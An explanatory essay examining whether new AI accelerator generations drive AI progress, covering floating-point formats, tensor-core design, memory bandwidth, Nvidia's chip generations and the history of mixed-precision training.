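# Do new generations of AI chips drive AI progress?

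## How AI chips compute, and the claim to be tested

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known, but Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei also make accelerators. Developers use accelerators to train models, which means adjusting billions of stored numbers until the model predicts well, and then to run the trained models, which is called inference. Every couple of years, a maker releases a new hardware generation with redesigned circuits and often new formats for storing numbers. Between generations, it may sell a refresh of the existing design.

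Chipmakers rate AI chips in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A teraFLOPS is a trillion FLOPS. Nvidia's Volta whitepaper (2017) rates the V100 chip at 125 teraFLOPS for neural-network work, and the company's specification for Rubin, its 2026 generation, gives 35,000. The Rubin figure is 280 times higher, but it is for 4-bit numbers, while the V100 figure is for 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin reaches 4,000 teraFLOPS, or 32 times the V100. The remaining factor of almost nine is available only to developers for whom 4-bit numbers are precise enough.

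Figures like these support an account in which researchers discover that neural networks tolerate less precise arithmetic, chip designers build circuits for it, and each new generation of chips turns the research into better AI. If so, an observer could judge the pace of AI progress from the pace of chip releases. This account combines three claims that can be true or false independently, and judging them takes some knowledge of what the chips do.

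### How a chip stores a number

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. For example, 2.7 equals +1.35 × 2¹. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits holds the exponent (here 1), and the rest hold the significand (here 1.35). The significand's leading 1 is always there, so the format stores only the fraction after it. Adding exponent bits widens the range of sizes a format can cover, while adding significand bits increases its precision by narrowing the gaps between neighbouring values.

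The chip has to round numbers when the format has few significand bits. FP4 stores one significand bit, so it can represent 2, 3 and 4 but nothing between them, and 2.7 becomes 3. The table shows 2.7 in four formats.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Largest value | 2.7 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.70000005 | 0.000002% |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.703125 | 0.1% |
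| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.75 | 1.9% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 11% |

Formats with the same number of bits can divide them differently between range and precision. According to Nvidia's slides on its Ampere generation, FP16 has five exponent bits and ten significand bits, so it is more precise than BF16 but overflows above 65,504. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 but gives up precision. FP8 has two layouts, E4M3 and E5M2. When Nvidia (2022) introduced its Hopper generation, it recommended E4M3 for computations that need more precision and E5M2 for those that need more range. E5M2 has five exponent bits and only two significand bits, so it rounds 2.7 to 2.5.

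FP4 is nearly useless for this work on its own because it is so coarse. Apart from the sign, it can represent only eight values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), so a weight of 0.02 would be rounded to zero. Chips therefore use block scaling, in which a small group of numbers shares one stored scale factor. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses an 8-bit scale for each block of 16 values and another scale for the whole array, so each number takes about 4.5 bits to store.

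### Matrix multiplication and the tensor core

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each output is a weighted sum, found by multiplying every input by its own weight and adding the products. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights, and the chip must do one multiplication and one addition per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). If the weights are written as one grid and the tokens' inputs as another, the whole job is a single matrix multiplication, which programmers call a GEMM. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations. Training uses further matrix multiplications to work out how each weight should change.

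As matrix arithmetic gets faster, the other operations take up a larger share of the running time. The attention step of a language model, which relates tokens to one another, also needs exponentials, which run on separate circuits. According to Nvidia, its chips went from 4.5 trillion exponentials per second in Hopper to only 5 trillion in Blackwell, the next generation, while the FP8 matrix rate increased by a factor of 2.5. Nvidia then doubled the exponential rate in the Blackwell Ultra refresh.

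An ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. A tensor core, which Nvidia introduced with Volta, multiplies two small matrices and adds a third, computing D = A × B + C in a single operation. In the V100, all four matrices are 4 × 4. The inputs A and B are in FP16, but the tensor core can add the products in FP32 so that rounding errors do not accumulate in the sum.

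The V100's rating follows from its design. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiply-adds, which count as 128 operations, and a tensor core does this once per clock tick. The chip has 640 tensor cores running at 1.53 billion ticks per second, which gives 125 teraFLOPS. Its 5,120 ordinary cores each do one multiply-add per tick, for a total of 15.7 teraFLOPS.

Nvidia advertised this as a twelvefold gain over the P100, the chip before it. Three factors in Nvidia's figures account for the gain. The V100's ordinary FP32 rate was about 1.5 times the P100's, because it had more cores and a slightly faster clock. Going from FP32 to FP16 doubled the rate, and the tensor core quadrupled it again (1.5 × 2 × 4 = 12). Shorter numbers therefore contributed less than the tensor core, although the tensor core required 16-bit inputs. Nvidia measured a gain of a little over nine times on actual matrix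 multiplications.

Nvidia published its own breakdown of the gain in peak speed from the A100, an Ampere chip, to its successor, the H100, the main Hopper chip. The H100's peak was about six times higher because it had 22 per cent more processing blocks, tensor cores twice as fast and a clock about 1.3 times faster, and because FP8 doubled the speed again. Without FP8, the gain is about threefold.

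### Peak throughput, bandwidth and utilisation

These ratings are all peak throughput, the most operations per second that a chip can perform in a given format. A real job also has to fetch numbers from memory, so its speed is separately limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from memory per second. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that a job achieves. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI inputs, put utilisation in training at somewhere between 20 and 70 per cent.

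The 8,192-by-8,192 layer shows both limits. An H100 can perform 989 teraFLOPS in BF16 and move 3.35 terabytes per second. At two bytes each, the layer's weights take up 134 megabytes.

Suppose first that a chatbot is writing a reply for a single user. It produces one token at a time, so the chip must read all the weights to multiply them by one column of numbers. Reading takes 40 microseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.14 microseconds, and the tensor cores are idle the rest of the time. Utilisation is about 0.3 per cent, and a chip with ten times the peak throughput would not finish any sooner.

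In a training run, the chip might process 4,096 tokens in the same layer together, so it reads each weight once and uses it in 4,096 multiplications. The arithmetic takes at least 556 microseconds. Reading the weights and inputs and writing the outputs takes 80 microseconds, and the chip can do most of that during the arithmetic, so the arithmetic limits the speed. For this layer on an H100, arithmetic starts to take longer than moving the data at roughly 300 tokens, which is one reason companies that serve chatbots group many users' requests together.

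Using fewer bits can speed up both the chatbot and the training job, but for different reasons. Storing the weights in 8 bits cuts the chatbot's time from 40 microseconds to 20. This works even on an older chip that has to convert each number back to 16 bits before multiplying, because its arithmetic circuits would otherwise be idle. The training job speeds up only if the chip can multiply 8-bit numbers directly. The H100 does this at twice its BF16 rate, which cuts the time from 556 microseconds to 278. So only part of the benefit of low precision depends on new arithmetic circuits.

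Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic throughput. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) reports that the V100 has twelve times the P100's training throughput but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Epoch AI found that, over a longer period, bandwidth doubled about every four years and FP32 throughput every 2.3 years. Peak throughput therefore overstates how much new chips improve memory-limited work.

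### Nvidia's generations from Volta to Rubin

Since Ampere, Nvidia has often published ratings that assume sparsity, meaning that two of every four weights are zero. The chip can skip those zeros, which doubles its nominal rate. Nvidia (2020) offered this mainly for inference and called its use in training an active research area. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists the sparse FP8 rate, 3,958 teraFLOPS, with an asterisk. Lockwood's reference notes give the dense rate, with nothing skipped, as 1,979 teraFLOPS. The table includes only dense rates.

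| Generation (chip) | Release or shipment | New tensor-core floating-point formats for AI | 16-bit teraFLOPS | FP8 teraFLOPS | FP4 teraFLOPS | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta (V100) | June 2017, release | FP16 | 125 | – | – | 0.9 |
| Ampere (A100) | May 2020, release | BF16, TF32 | 312 | – | – | 1.6 |
| Hopper (H100) | 2023, volume | FP8 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | late 2024, volume | FP6, FP4 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 |
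| Blackwell Ultra (refresh) | August 2025, release | none | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 |
| Rubin | second half of 2026, first systems | none | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 19.2 |

The throughput figures agree with Nvidia's documents, except that the 16-bit entries for the two Blackwell rows come from Epoch AI's hardware database. That database rates the B200, a version for other servers, slightly lower at 2,200. The dates are less certain. Release dates also come from Epoch AI, and a release can come before the first shipment. Volume dates come from Lynskey's lecture slides, in *Inside Hopper*, and from *Inside Blackwell*. Lynskey dates Hopper's announcement to March 2022 and its volume supply to 2023, so the choice of starting point can shift a generation's date by most of a year.

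Rubin's launch shows how much headline figures can overstate a chip's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 50 petaFLOPS in NVFP4, five times Blackwell's figure. Nvidia's specification lists that as Rubin's sparse performance. Its dense performance is 35 petaFLOPS, three and a half times Blackwell's. The advertised memory bandwidth has also fallen, from 22 terabytes per second at launch to 19.2.

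How much a buyer gains depends on the format. Blackwell Ultra has 50% more memory than Blackwell and computes exponentials faster, which helps in any format, but its peak matrix rate rose by 50% in FP4 and stayed the same in BF16 and FP8. (The FP8 rate of 10 petaFLOPS in a table in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, double Blackwell's, is Nvidia's sparse figure. Nvidia elsewhere puts the chip's dense FP4 rate at three times its FP8 rate.) To make FP4 faster, Nvidia reduced the chip's performance in 8-bit integers and in FP64, the format used in scientific computing. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores for FP4 and FP8 only, so BF16 became only 1.6 times as fast. SemiAnalysis interprets this as a bet that most training and inference will move to the shorter formats.

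Some of the growth also comes from bigger chips that draw more power. The V100 had 21 billion transistors and drew 300 watts, while Blackwell Ultra joins two large dies with a total of 208 billion transistors and draws up to 1,400 watts.

Other companies' chips also have matrix circuits, which Nvidia calls "tensor cores" in its own chips. Google developed the BF16 format, and its TPU v2 reached 45 teraFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic in 2017. Epoch AI's database lists Google's Trillium (2024) at about 920 teraFLOPS in 16-bit formats, Amazon's Trainium2 (2024) at 670 and Huawei's Ascend 920 (2025) at 900, all near the H100. AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, was rated at 1,300, higher than the H100. Google, AMD and Amazon have since announced faster chips. The industry's release schedule is therefore not the same as Nvidia's, and a late Nvidia chip would hurt Google, which trains its models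 on its own chips, much less than it would hurt Nvidia's customers.

### The three claims

The delivery claim is that research on low-precision arithmetic delivers its full benefit only once chips support it. The best evidence would come from running the same low-precision method on a chip with circuits for the format and on one without. A large speed-up on the first chip and little on the second would support the claim. So would finding that formats worked in research papers for years but spread only after a chip could compute in them. The claim would be weaker if software on existing chips captured most of the benefit, or if developers had trained leading models in a format before hardware supported it. The word "full" matters because, as the chatbot example shows, a memory-limited job can get its saving on old hardware. The claim is therefore most plausible for training and for inference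 on large batches.

The claim to be tested is that new generations of chips account for a large share of AI progress. Testing it means separating the contributions of better chips, more chips and longer training runs, and better methods. The claim gains support if performance per chip explains much of the growth in training compute, and that growth explains much of the gain in capability. It loses support if most of the growth in compute came from spending, or if methods improved quickly on unchanged hardware. In 2023, Epoch AI thought that progress had come in large part from scaling up compute and that better hardware had played "a modest role". That is evidence against the claim, but it is not decisive. The survey's 2.3-year doubling time is for FP32 alone, so it leaves out the gain from new number formats. Epoch AI separately estimated that 16-bit tensor arithmetic ran, on average, about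 eight times as fast as FP32 on the same chip.

The signal claim is that less frequent chip releases would indicate slower growth in AI capability. The historical record would support this claim if longer gaps between accelerators were followed by slower improvement in models while spending and methods stayed roughly constant. Steady or faster improvement through a long gap would count against it. The claim also depends on which releases one counts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes a new architecture every couple of years and an updated product every year. If Nvidia skipped a refresh such as Blackwell Ultra, releases would come half as often, but a developer training in BF16 would lose only the extra memory and faster computation of exponentials, not peak matrix throughput.

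None of the claims implies the others. New chips could be the only way to get the full benefit of 4-bit arithmetic, while that benefit is only a small part of AI progress. The delivery claim would then be true and the driver claim false. Conversely, chips could drive progress mainly through more transistors, more memory and faster links between chips, with number formats contributing little.

The signal claim can fail even if the other two hold, because release cadence doesn't reflect how much each new chip improves on the last. A fourfold gain every two years and an eightfold gain every three both amount to doubling each year, but the second schedule looks slower. Cadence also doesn't reflect how many chips developers buy, and those who can't get a new chip can buy more of the old one. The signal could also be accurate even if chips don't drive progress. A collapse in AI investment would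 delay chip designs and shrink training runs at the same time, so someone watching the release schedule would correctly predict a slowdown that the chip delay didn't cause.

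## Why low-precision arithmetic needs new circuits

Software can round a model's numbers to 4 bits on any chip, but the chip's multipliers, and the wiring and instructions that keep them busy, determine whether the rounding speeds up the arithmetic. The maker fixes all of these when it designs the chip, and the delivery claim depends on this. Shorter numbers allow much smaller multipliers, but the speed gain is a good deal less than the change in multiplier size alone would suggest.

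### How a multiplier grows with the significand

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their significands. Adding the exponents takes little circuitry. The chip multiplies the significands by long multiplication in binary, multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other and then adding up the results. Two significands of p bits produce p² one-bit products, each with its own gate, and the adder circuitry that sums them also grows roughly in proportion to p².

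FP4 stores one significand bit, but the multiplier also handles the leading 1, so p is 2. To multiply 1.5 by 3, the multiplier computes binary 1.1 times 1.1 and then shifts the binary point, which needs a grid of four entries. BF16 significands have 8 bits including the leading 1, so the same multiplication needs 64 entries.

| Format | Significand bits, including the leading 1 | One-bit products | Relative to FP32 |
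|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 100% |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 21% |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 11% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 16 | 2.8% |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 3 | 9 | 1.6% |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 4 | 0.7% |

WikiChip, a reference site on chip design, gives the same percentages for FP16 and BF16. Real circuits follow the rule fairly closely. Wang and Kanwar (2019) write in *BFloat16* that Google chose BF16 for its TPUs partly because a BF16 multiplier is about half the size of an FP16 one and an eighth the size of an FP32 one. In his keynote *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) listed the areas of circuits designed for the same manufacturing process. The FP32 multiplier takes 7,700 square micrometres and the FP16 multiplier takes 1,640, a ratio of 4.7, compared with the 4.8 the rule predicts. The rule is less accurate for integers. Dally's 32-bit integer multiplier is 12 times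 the size of the 8-bit one, while the rule predicts 16 times.

### Why halving the bits usually only doubles the speed

By the square rule, 16 FP4 multipliers fit in the space of one BF16 multiplier, but Blackwell's FP4 rate is only four times its BF16 rate. Usually, each halving of the bits doubles the rate, as it does on the A100. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) gives that chip's dense peak as 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats, 624 trillion in 8-bit integers and 1,248 trillion in 4-bit integers.

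Some of the gain is missing because the accumulator, the circuit that keeps the running sum, doesn't shrink along with the multiplier. A product of two short numbers needs a longer format (1.5 × 3 is 4.5, which FP4 can't represent), and a sum of thousands of products needs a longer one still. Google's TPUs therefore multiply in BF16 but add in FP32.

By Dally's figures, an FP32 adder takes 4,184 square micrometres, and a unit that multiplies and adds in FP32 takes 11,884. With an FP16 multiplier instead, the unit takes 5,824. The new multiplier is about a fifth the size of the old one, but only twice as many units fit on the chip because each still needs the FP32 adder. Even if the multiplier took no space, only 2.8 times as many would fit.

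Matrix circuits can do better than this, because they add many products together and share some of the circuitry. In the design that *INT v.s. FP* (2025) models, one normaliser (the circuit that puts a sum back into standard floating-point form) serves a whole row of multipliers. But the chip has to shift products with different exponents into line before adding them, which takes more circuitry. At 4 bits, *LLM-FP4* (2023) found that the adder used the most circuitry in a floating-point unit, while the multiplier used the most in an integer unit. *Towards Cheaper Inference in Deep Networks with Lower Bit-Width Accumulators* (2024) estimated that replacing an FP32 accumulator with a 12-bit one would cut a multiply-add unit's gate count by 63 per cent. These smaller accumulators are experimental, and a model has to remain accurate despite the extra rounding in its sums.

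The other limit is how fast numbers reach the multipliers. Suppose a tensor core receives 32 bytes of matrix A and 32 bytes of matrix B in each clock tick. In FP16, that is two 4 × 4 matrices, which take 64 multiply-adds to multiply. In FP8, the same bytes hold a 4 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4 matrix, which take 128. The output is still 4 × 4, so the core needs no more accumulators to hold the running sums. FP8 therefore doubles throughput with the same wiring, but quadrupling it would take more wires or more accumulators.

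Multiplier size alone does not determine a format's speed. TF32's significand is exactly as long as FP16's, so the two formats need multipliers of the same size, but on the A100 TF32 runs at 156 teraFLOPS, half the FP16 rate. TF32 is a 19-bit format that Nvidia stores in 32 bits, twice as many as FP16 uses. BF16 could use multipliers half the size of FP16's, but it runs no faster than FP16 because Nvidia's tensor cores support both formats and need multipliers big enough for FP16.

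Moving numbers also uses more energy than multiplying them. In Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules and reading a 32-bit number from off-chip memory takes 640. Halving the number of bits only halves the energy used to read a number, rather than quartering it. *Learning from Students* (2024) assumes that multiply-add units take up about 10 per cent of a typical accelerator and memory about 60 per cent, so most of the chip does not shrink with the square of the significand's width.

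If a chip maker keeps the same wiring, halving the number of bits in each value only doubles the arithmetic rate. With Rubin's wider tensor cores, the FP8 rate is more than four times the 16-bit rate.

### Spreading the cost of an instruction

A chip also uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it applies to. Dally put this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, whatever the instruction does. The table uses his figures, which are for an old 45-nanometre process, so the ratios matter more than the absolute values.

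| Instruction | What it does | Energy for arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one FP16 multiply-add | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| HDP4A | four multiply-adds | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| HMMA | FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 | 30 | 21% |
| IMMA | 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 30 | 16% |

Dally gives the overhead as 2,000, 500, 22 and 16 per cent. The first two figures divide the overhead by the energy of the arithmetic, while the last two appear to divide it by the total energy. StatNano (2023), which reposted IEEE Spectrum's article on the keynote, describes the 16 per cent as a share of the arithmetic, but on that basis it would be 19 per cent. The inconsistency makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was, but it was still very large. If HMMA stands for the 64 multiply-adds that a V100 tensor core does in one clock cycle,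 each multiply-add uses 2.2 picojoules, including its share of the overhead, while a separate HFMA instruction uses 31.5.

Without matrix instructions, low precision would save little energy. In Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplication and addition together take 4.6 picojoules, and the FP16 versions take 1.5, about a third as much. But with 30 picojoules of overhead added to each, the totals are 34.6 and 31.5, a saving of only 9 per cent. A chip therefore needs both low-precision multipliers and an instruction that uses many of them at once, and software can't supply either.

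Dally's figures also imply that this source of gains is nearly used up. Overhead accounts for only about a sixth of an IMMA instruction's energy, so eliminating it would save no more than that.

### When a chip lacks the format

The H100 has no FP4 circuits, but a developer can still use it to run a model with 4-bit weights. In the 8,192-by-8,192 layer from the earlier example, NVFP4 would reduce the weights from 134 megabytes to 38. The chip would read the 4-bit weights from memory, and its ordinary cores would convert each one to BF16, applying the block's scale factor. The tensor cores would then multiply in BF16 as usual.

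When the chatbot is writing to a single user, reading the weights would take 11 microseconds instead of 40. Converting them adds little time in this case, as with 8-bit weights, so a chip that came out before Nvidia introduced NVFP4 could still give the user nearly all of the 3.6-fold speed-up.

A batch of 4,096 tokens runs no faster, because the tensor cores do the same BF16 multiplications as before. They still need at least 556 microseconds, plus any time the conversion adds. If the model still works well with 8-bit inputs, converting to FP8 instead halves that minimum. A Blackwell chip would need at least 220 microseconds in BF16 and 55 in FP4. Software has no practical way to get this fourfold speedup from BF16 circuits, which is the strongest form of the delivery claim. Even on Blackwell, the developer has to lower the precision of the inputs as well as the weights, because the FP4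 circuits don't accept 16-bit inputs.

Between these two cases, the benefit of 4-bit storage fades as more users share the chip. On the H100, the layer keeps the full 3.6-fold gain up to about 80 tokens at a time. After that, arithmetic sets the pace, and by about 300 tokens the layer runs no faster with 4-bit weights than with BF16 weights. (They still take up less memory, which can reduce the number of chips a model needs.)

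Google's results with BF16 show roughly how much shorter storage helps without new circuits. TPUs multiply in BF16 even when a program keeps its numbers in FP32. Wang and Kanwar reported that also storing more of the numbers in BF16 during training gave gains of 4 to 47 per cent, with an average of 13.9 per cent. The improvement was modest because the chips were already doing the multiplication in BF16.

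Chips have lacked longer formats as well as shorter ones. A TPU's matrix unit has only BF16 multipliers, so it multiplies FP32 numbers in several passes. Each number's 24-bit significand splits into three 8-bit pieces, and multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other takes nine BF16 multiplications, as the square rule predicts. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the Pascal generation of 2016, AI programs could use 16-bit precision on Nvidia's GPUs only through software emulation.

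A new chip can also be much slower than its predecessor in a particular format. Epoch AI lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second and the later Blackwell Ultra at 160 trillion. A developer whose model runs in 8-bit integers would lose most of the arithmetic speed by upgrading, unless the model also works in FP8. Chipmakers decide which low-precision research to build circuits for, and they may not choose the research a given developer relies on.

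### Dally's thousandfold gain

The best-known estimate of what all this has added up to comes from Dally's 2023 keynote. He said that the inference performance of a single Nvidia chip had risen 1,000-fold in ten years, and he split the gain into four factors:

- number representation, 16x
- complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication, 12.5x
- manufacturing process, from 28 nanometres to 5, 2.5x
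- sparsity, 2x

*Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on Nvidia's blog, calls this trend "Huang's law" after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and credits the name to IEEE Spectrum.

The 1,000-fold gain comes from comparing the K20X, a 2012 chip rated at 3.94 trillion operations per second in FP32, with the H100, rated at 4,000 trillion in 8-bit formats with sparsity. Other H100 ratings give very different gains.

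| H100 rating | Trillion operations per second | Multiple of the K20X's FP32 rating |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 17 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 490 | 124 |
| FP16 or BF16, tensor cores | 989 | 251 |
| FP8 or INT8, tensor cores | 1,979 | 502 |
| FP8 or INT8, with sparsity | 3,958 | 1,005 |

The last doubling comes from sparsity, and Dally counts it in full. Without it, the gain is about 500-fold. A developer gets the doubling only if the model still works with half its weights set to zero. Dally had said in 2022 that a real energy saving from sparsity was "surprisingly difficult" to get, although he called Nvidia's version a great start.

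The ratings are also peak speeds, and inference is often limited by memory. In Dally's slides, the 2012 generation had 250 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H100 has 3,350, or 13 times as much. Reading 8-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones gives another factor of four, which doesn't require new hardware. Together, these would make a chatbot serving one user run about 54 times faster on the H100, not 1,000 times.

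When arithmetic limits the work, peak throughput can be a fair guide to speed. Dally reported that H100s trained models up to 6.7 times as fast as the first A100 entries in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and that better software alone had made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast. Dividing 6.7 by 2.5 suggests that the hardware gain was about 2.7-fold, not far below the 3.2-fold rise in peak 16-bit throughput. This is only a rough check, because 6.7 and 2.5 are both best cases and may come from different tests.

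How Dally divides the gain among his four factors is harder to defend than his total. Together, the H100's ordinary FP32 cores are 17 times as fast as the K20X's, and none of that gain came from shorter numbers, matrix instructions or sparsity. Dally attributes only a 2.5-fold gain to his remaining factor, the manufacturing process. Most of the rest must come from fitting more cores on the chip and supplying more power (300 watts for the 2012 generation, 700 for the H100), neither of which he counts separately.

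The 16 for number representation seems to come from the square rule, not from measured speeds. Going from 32 bits to 8 divides the length by four, and four squared is 16. On the H100, going from TF32 to 8-bit formats raises peak throughput only fourfold. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that Dally used the same 16 for the energy saving in an earlier talk. In its coverage of a talk Dally gave a few months before the keynote, The Next Platform (2023) broke the same 1,000 down into factors of 4 for precision, 100 for instructions and architecture, and 2.5 for process.

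Either number can be defended, because the factors depend on one another and there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Smaller multipliers leave room for more of them, so some of the tensor core's speed comes from its short formats. Even TF32 multiplies 11-bit significands instead of 24-bit ones. The figure of 16 is the one most favourable to number formats. The 12.5 for complex instructions is exactly 1,000 divided by the product of the other three factors, which suggests that Dally calculated it that way and did not measure it.

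In his next update, *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to Blackwell's sparse FP4 rating and claimed a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years. He raised the factor for number representation from 16 to 32, which matches the actual doubling in throughput, rather than to 64, as the square rule would have required. He also added a factor of two for die size, since Blackwell joins two dies. He put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold, so the remaining factor of four came from chips drawing more power.

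Dally works for Nvidia, which sells the chips, and in 2023 he attributed a factor of 400 in the 1,000-fold gain to things Nvidia designs and a factor of 2.5 to the manufacturing process it buys from TSMC. That is a reason to check his split against other data, but not to doubt the ratings themselves, which Nvidia publishes and which produce his total exactly.

### The same decade in a single format

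Epoch AI tracks the ratings of chips from many makers and compares each format only with itself. It found that ratings for 16-bit arithmetic grew 36 per cent a year, which compounds to about 22-fold over ten years. It found a similar trend in FP32, and the 17-fold rise from the K20X to the H100 is close to that trend.

Epoch AI separately measures the gain from tensor cores and shorter formats. Compared with ordinary FP32 arithmetic, chips were on average about 6 times as fast in TF32, 11 times as fast in 16-bit tensor arithmetic and 13 times as fast in 8-bit integers. It attributes to these features about half of the overall improvement since they arrived. It reports a 59-fold gain for the H100 in 8-bit integers, but this matches the sparse rating, and the gain is 30-fold using the dense figures in its own table.

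Most of the gap between 22 and 1,000 disappears when the two estimates count the same things. Multiplying Epoch AI's 22-fold trend by its average gain of 13 for 8-bit arithmetic gives about 290, and counting sparsity doubles that to about 570. The remaining gap is mainly the difference between an average over many chips and Nvidia's flagship. The H100's gains are 17-fold for FP32, 30-fold for the move to 8-bit tensor arithmetic and 2-fold for sparsity, which multiply to about 1,000.

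The 36 per cent figure also has problems. Epoch AI's 16-bit series uses the ordinary-core rate for the H100, 130 teraFLOPS, but the tensor-core rate for the B200, 2,200 teraFLOPS. The series therefore rises 17-fold between two chips released 18 months apart, while the 16-bit tensor rate only slightly more than doubled. The series is meant to exclude tensor cores, but some of its growth may come from them. When Epoch AI launched the database, it put growth in raw operations per second at about 20 per cent a year, which would be only sixfold over ten years.

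FP32 ratings avoid this problem but have become less relevant. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in the formats developers use for training, but its FP32 rate of 62 teraFLOPS is slightly lower. A series that used only ordinary FP32 would therefore show no progress between the two chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that gains from tensor cores should count as ordinary progress because AI work runs on them, but that comparisons should keep the number format fixed and exclude sparsity. For Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, they found that 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years and FP32 throughput every 1.67 years. Over ten years, those rates would give gains of about 127-fold and 63-fold. They think Huang's law overstates progress because it mixes formats, and they put its growth estimate at nearly double their own.

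Their 16-bit figure is probably the best guide to how much a developer who stayed with one format gained from buying new Nvidia chips, at least where arithmetic limited speed. A developer who also moved to shorter formats gained more, but in steps. Going from 16 bits to 8 on an H100 doubles the peak rate once, and doubling it again requires a chip with 4-bit circuits and a model that can use them.

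## How number formats moved from research papers to chips to trained models

A circuit for a short number format is useful for training only if models can learn in that format. Since 2015, developers have worked out how to train models in FP16, BF16, FP8 and block-scaled 4-bit numbers. If the delivery claim is right, researchers should have got each format working in experiments first, and developers should have used it for large models only once a chip could multiply in it. FP16, FP8 and the 4-bit formats roughly follow that order. BF16 doesn't, because Google put it in a chip before anyone published a detailed study of it.

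### FP16 and vanishing gradients

In each training step, the model makes predictions and the software calculates a loss, which measures how wrong they were. The chip then works backwards through the layers to find a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Many gradients are tiny. FP16 can't represent nonzero numbers closer to zero than 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006), so smaller gradients become zero and don't contribute to the weight updates.

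Researchers had shown by 2015 that 16-bit numbers were enough to train small image classifiers. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of Baidu and Nvidia, introduced the method that worked on large networks. It reported that about 5 per cent of the weight gradients in one speech-recognition model were too small to represent in FP16, and that an image-detection model called SSD failed to train in FP16.

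Their remedy for small gradients was loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss by a constant before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same constant. It then divides the gradients by that constant before updating the weights. A factor of 8 was enough for SSD, which then slightly outscored the FP32 version. Other networks need much larger factors. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every first-layer gradient was zero without scaling, and 36 per cent were still zero with a factor of 65,536.

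If the factor is too large, gradients overflow above 65,504, so modern software adjusts it automatically. In the usual procedure, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), when a gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers the factor. After a long enough run without overflows, it raises the factor again.

Small updates can also vanish when the chip adds them to a weight. Just above 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. A thousand such updates should bring the weight to 1.1, but in FP16 it stays at 1. Narang and colleagues therefore kept a master copy of the weights in FP32, added the updates to it, and made a new FP16 copy for each step. When they left out the master copy, the speech model's accuracy fell by 80 per cent in relative terms. Some networks also needed the chip to add up products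 in FP32, as the V100's tensor cores can.

This combination is called mixed-precision training. Narang and colleagues ran the speech models on older GPUs, storing numbers in FP16 and emulating the V100's arithmetic. They could test accuracy this way, but they needed a chip like the V100 to make the arithmetic faster. In 2019, Facebook used mixed precision on V100s to train RoBERTa, a well-known language model.

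### BF16, which reached a chip first

BF16 has the same range as FP32, down to about 10⁻³⁸, so small gradients don't round to zero and training doesn't need loss scaling. But the gap between 1 and the next value is about 0.008, so an update of 0.1 per cent of a weight's size would be lost to rounding. Training in BF16 therefore usually still needs FP32 master weights.

Google's 2015 whitepaper on its TensorFlow software described shortening FP32 numbers to 16 bits, by dropping significand bits, to send less data between machines. In 2017, Google's TPU v2 chip multiplied numbers in that format, now called BF16. Google designed both the software and the chip, so the idea didn't have to pass through the research literature to reach hardware. Google trained BERT, an influential early language model, on TPUs in 2018. Researchers at Intel and Facebook published a broad study of BF16 training in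 2019.

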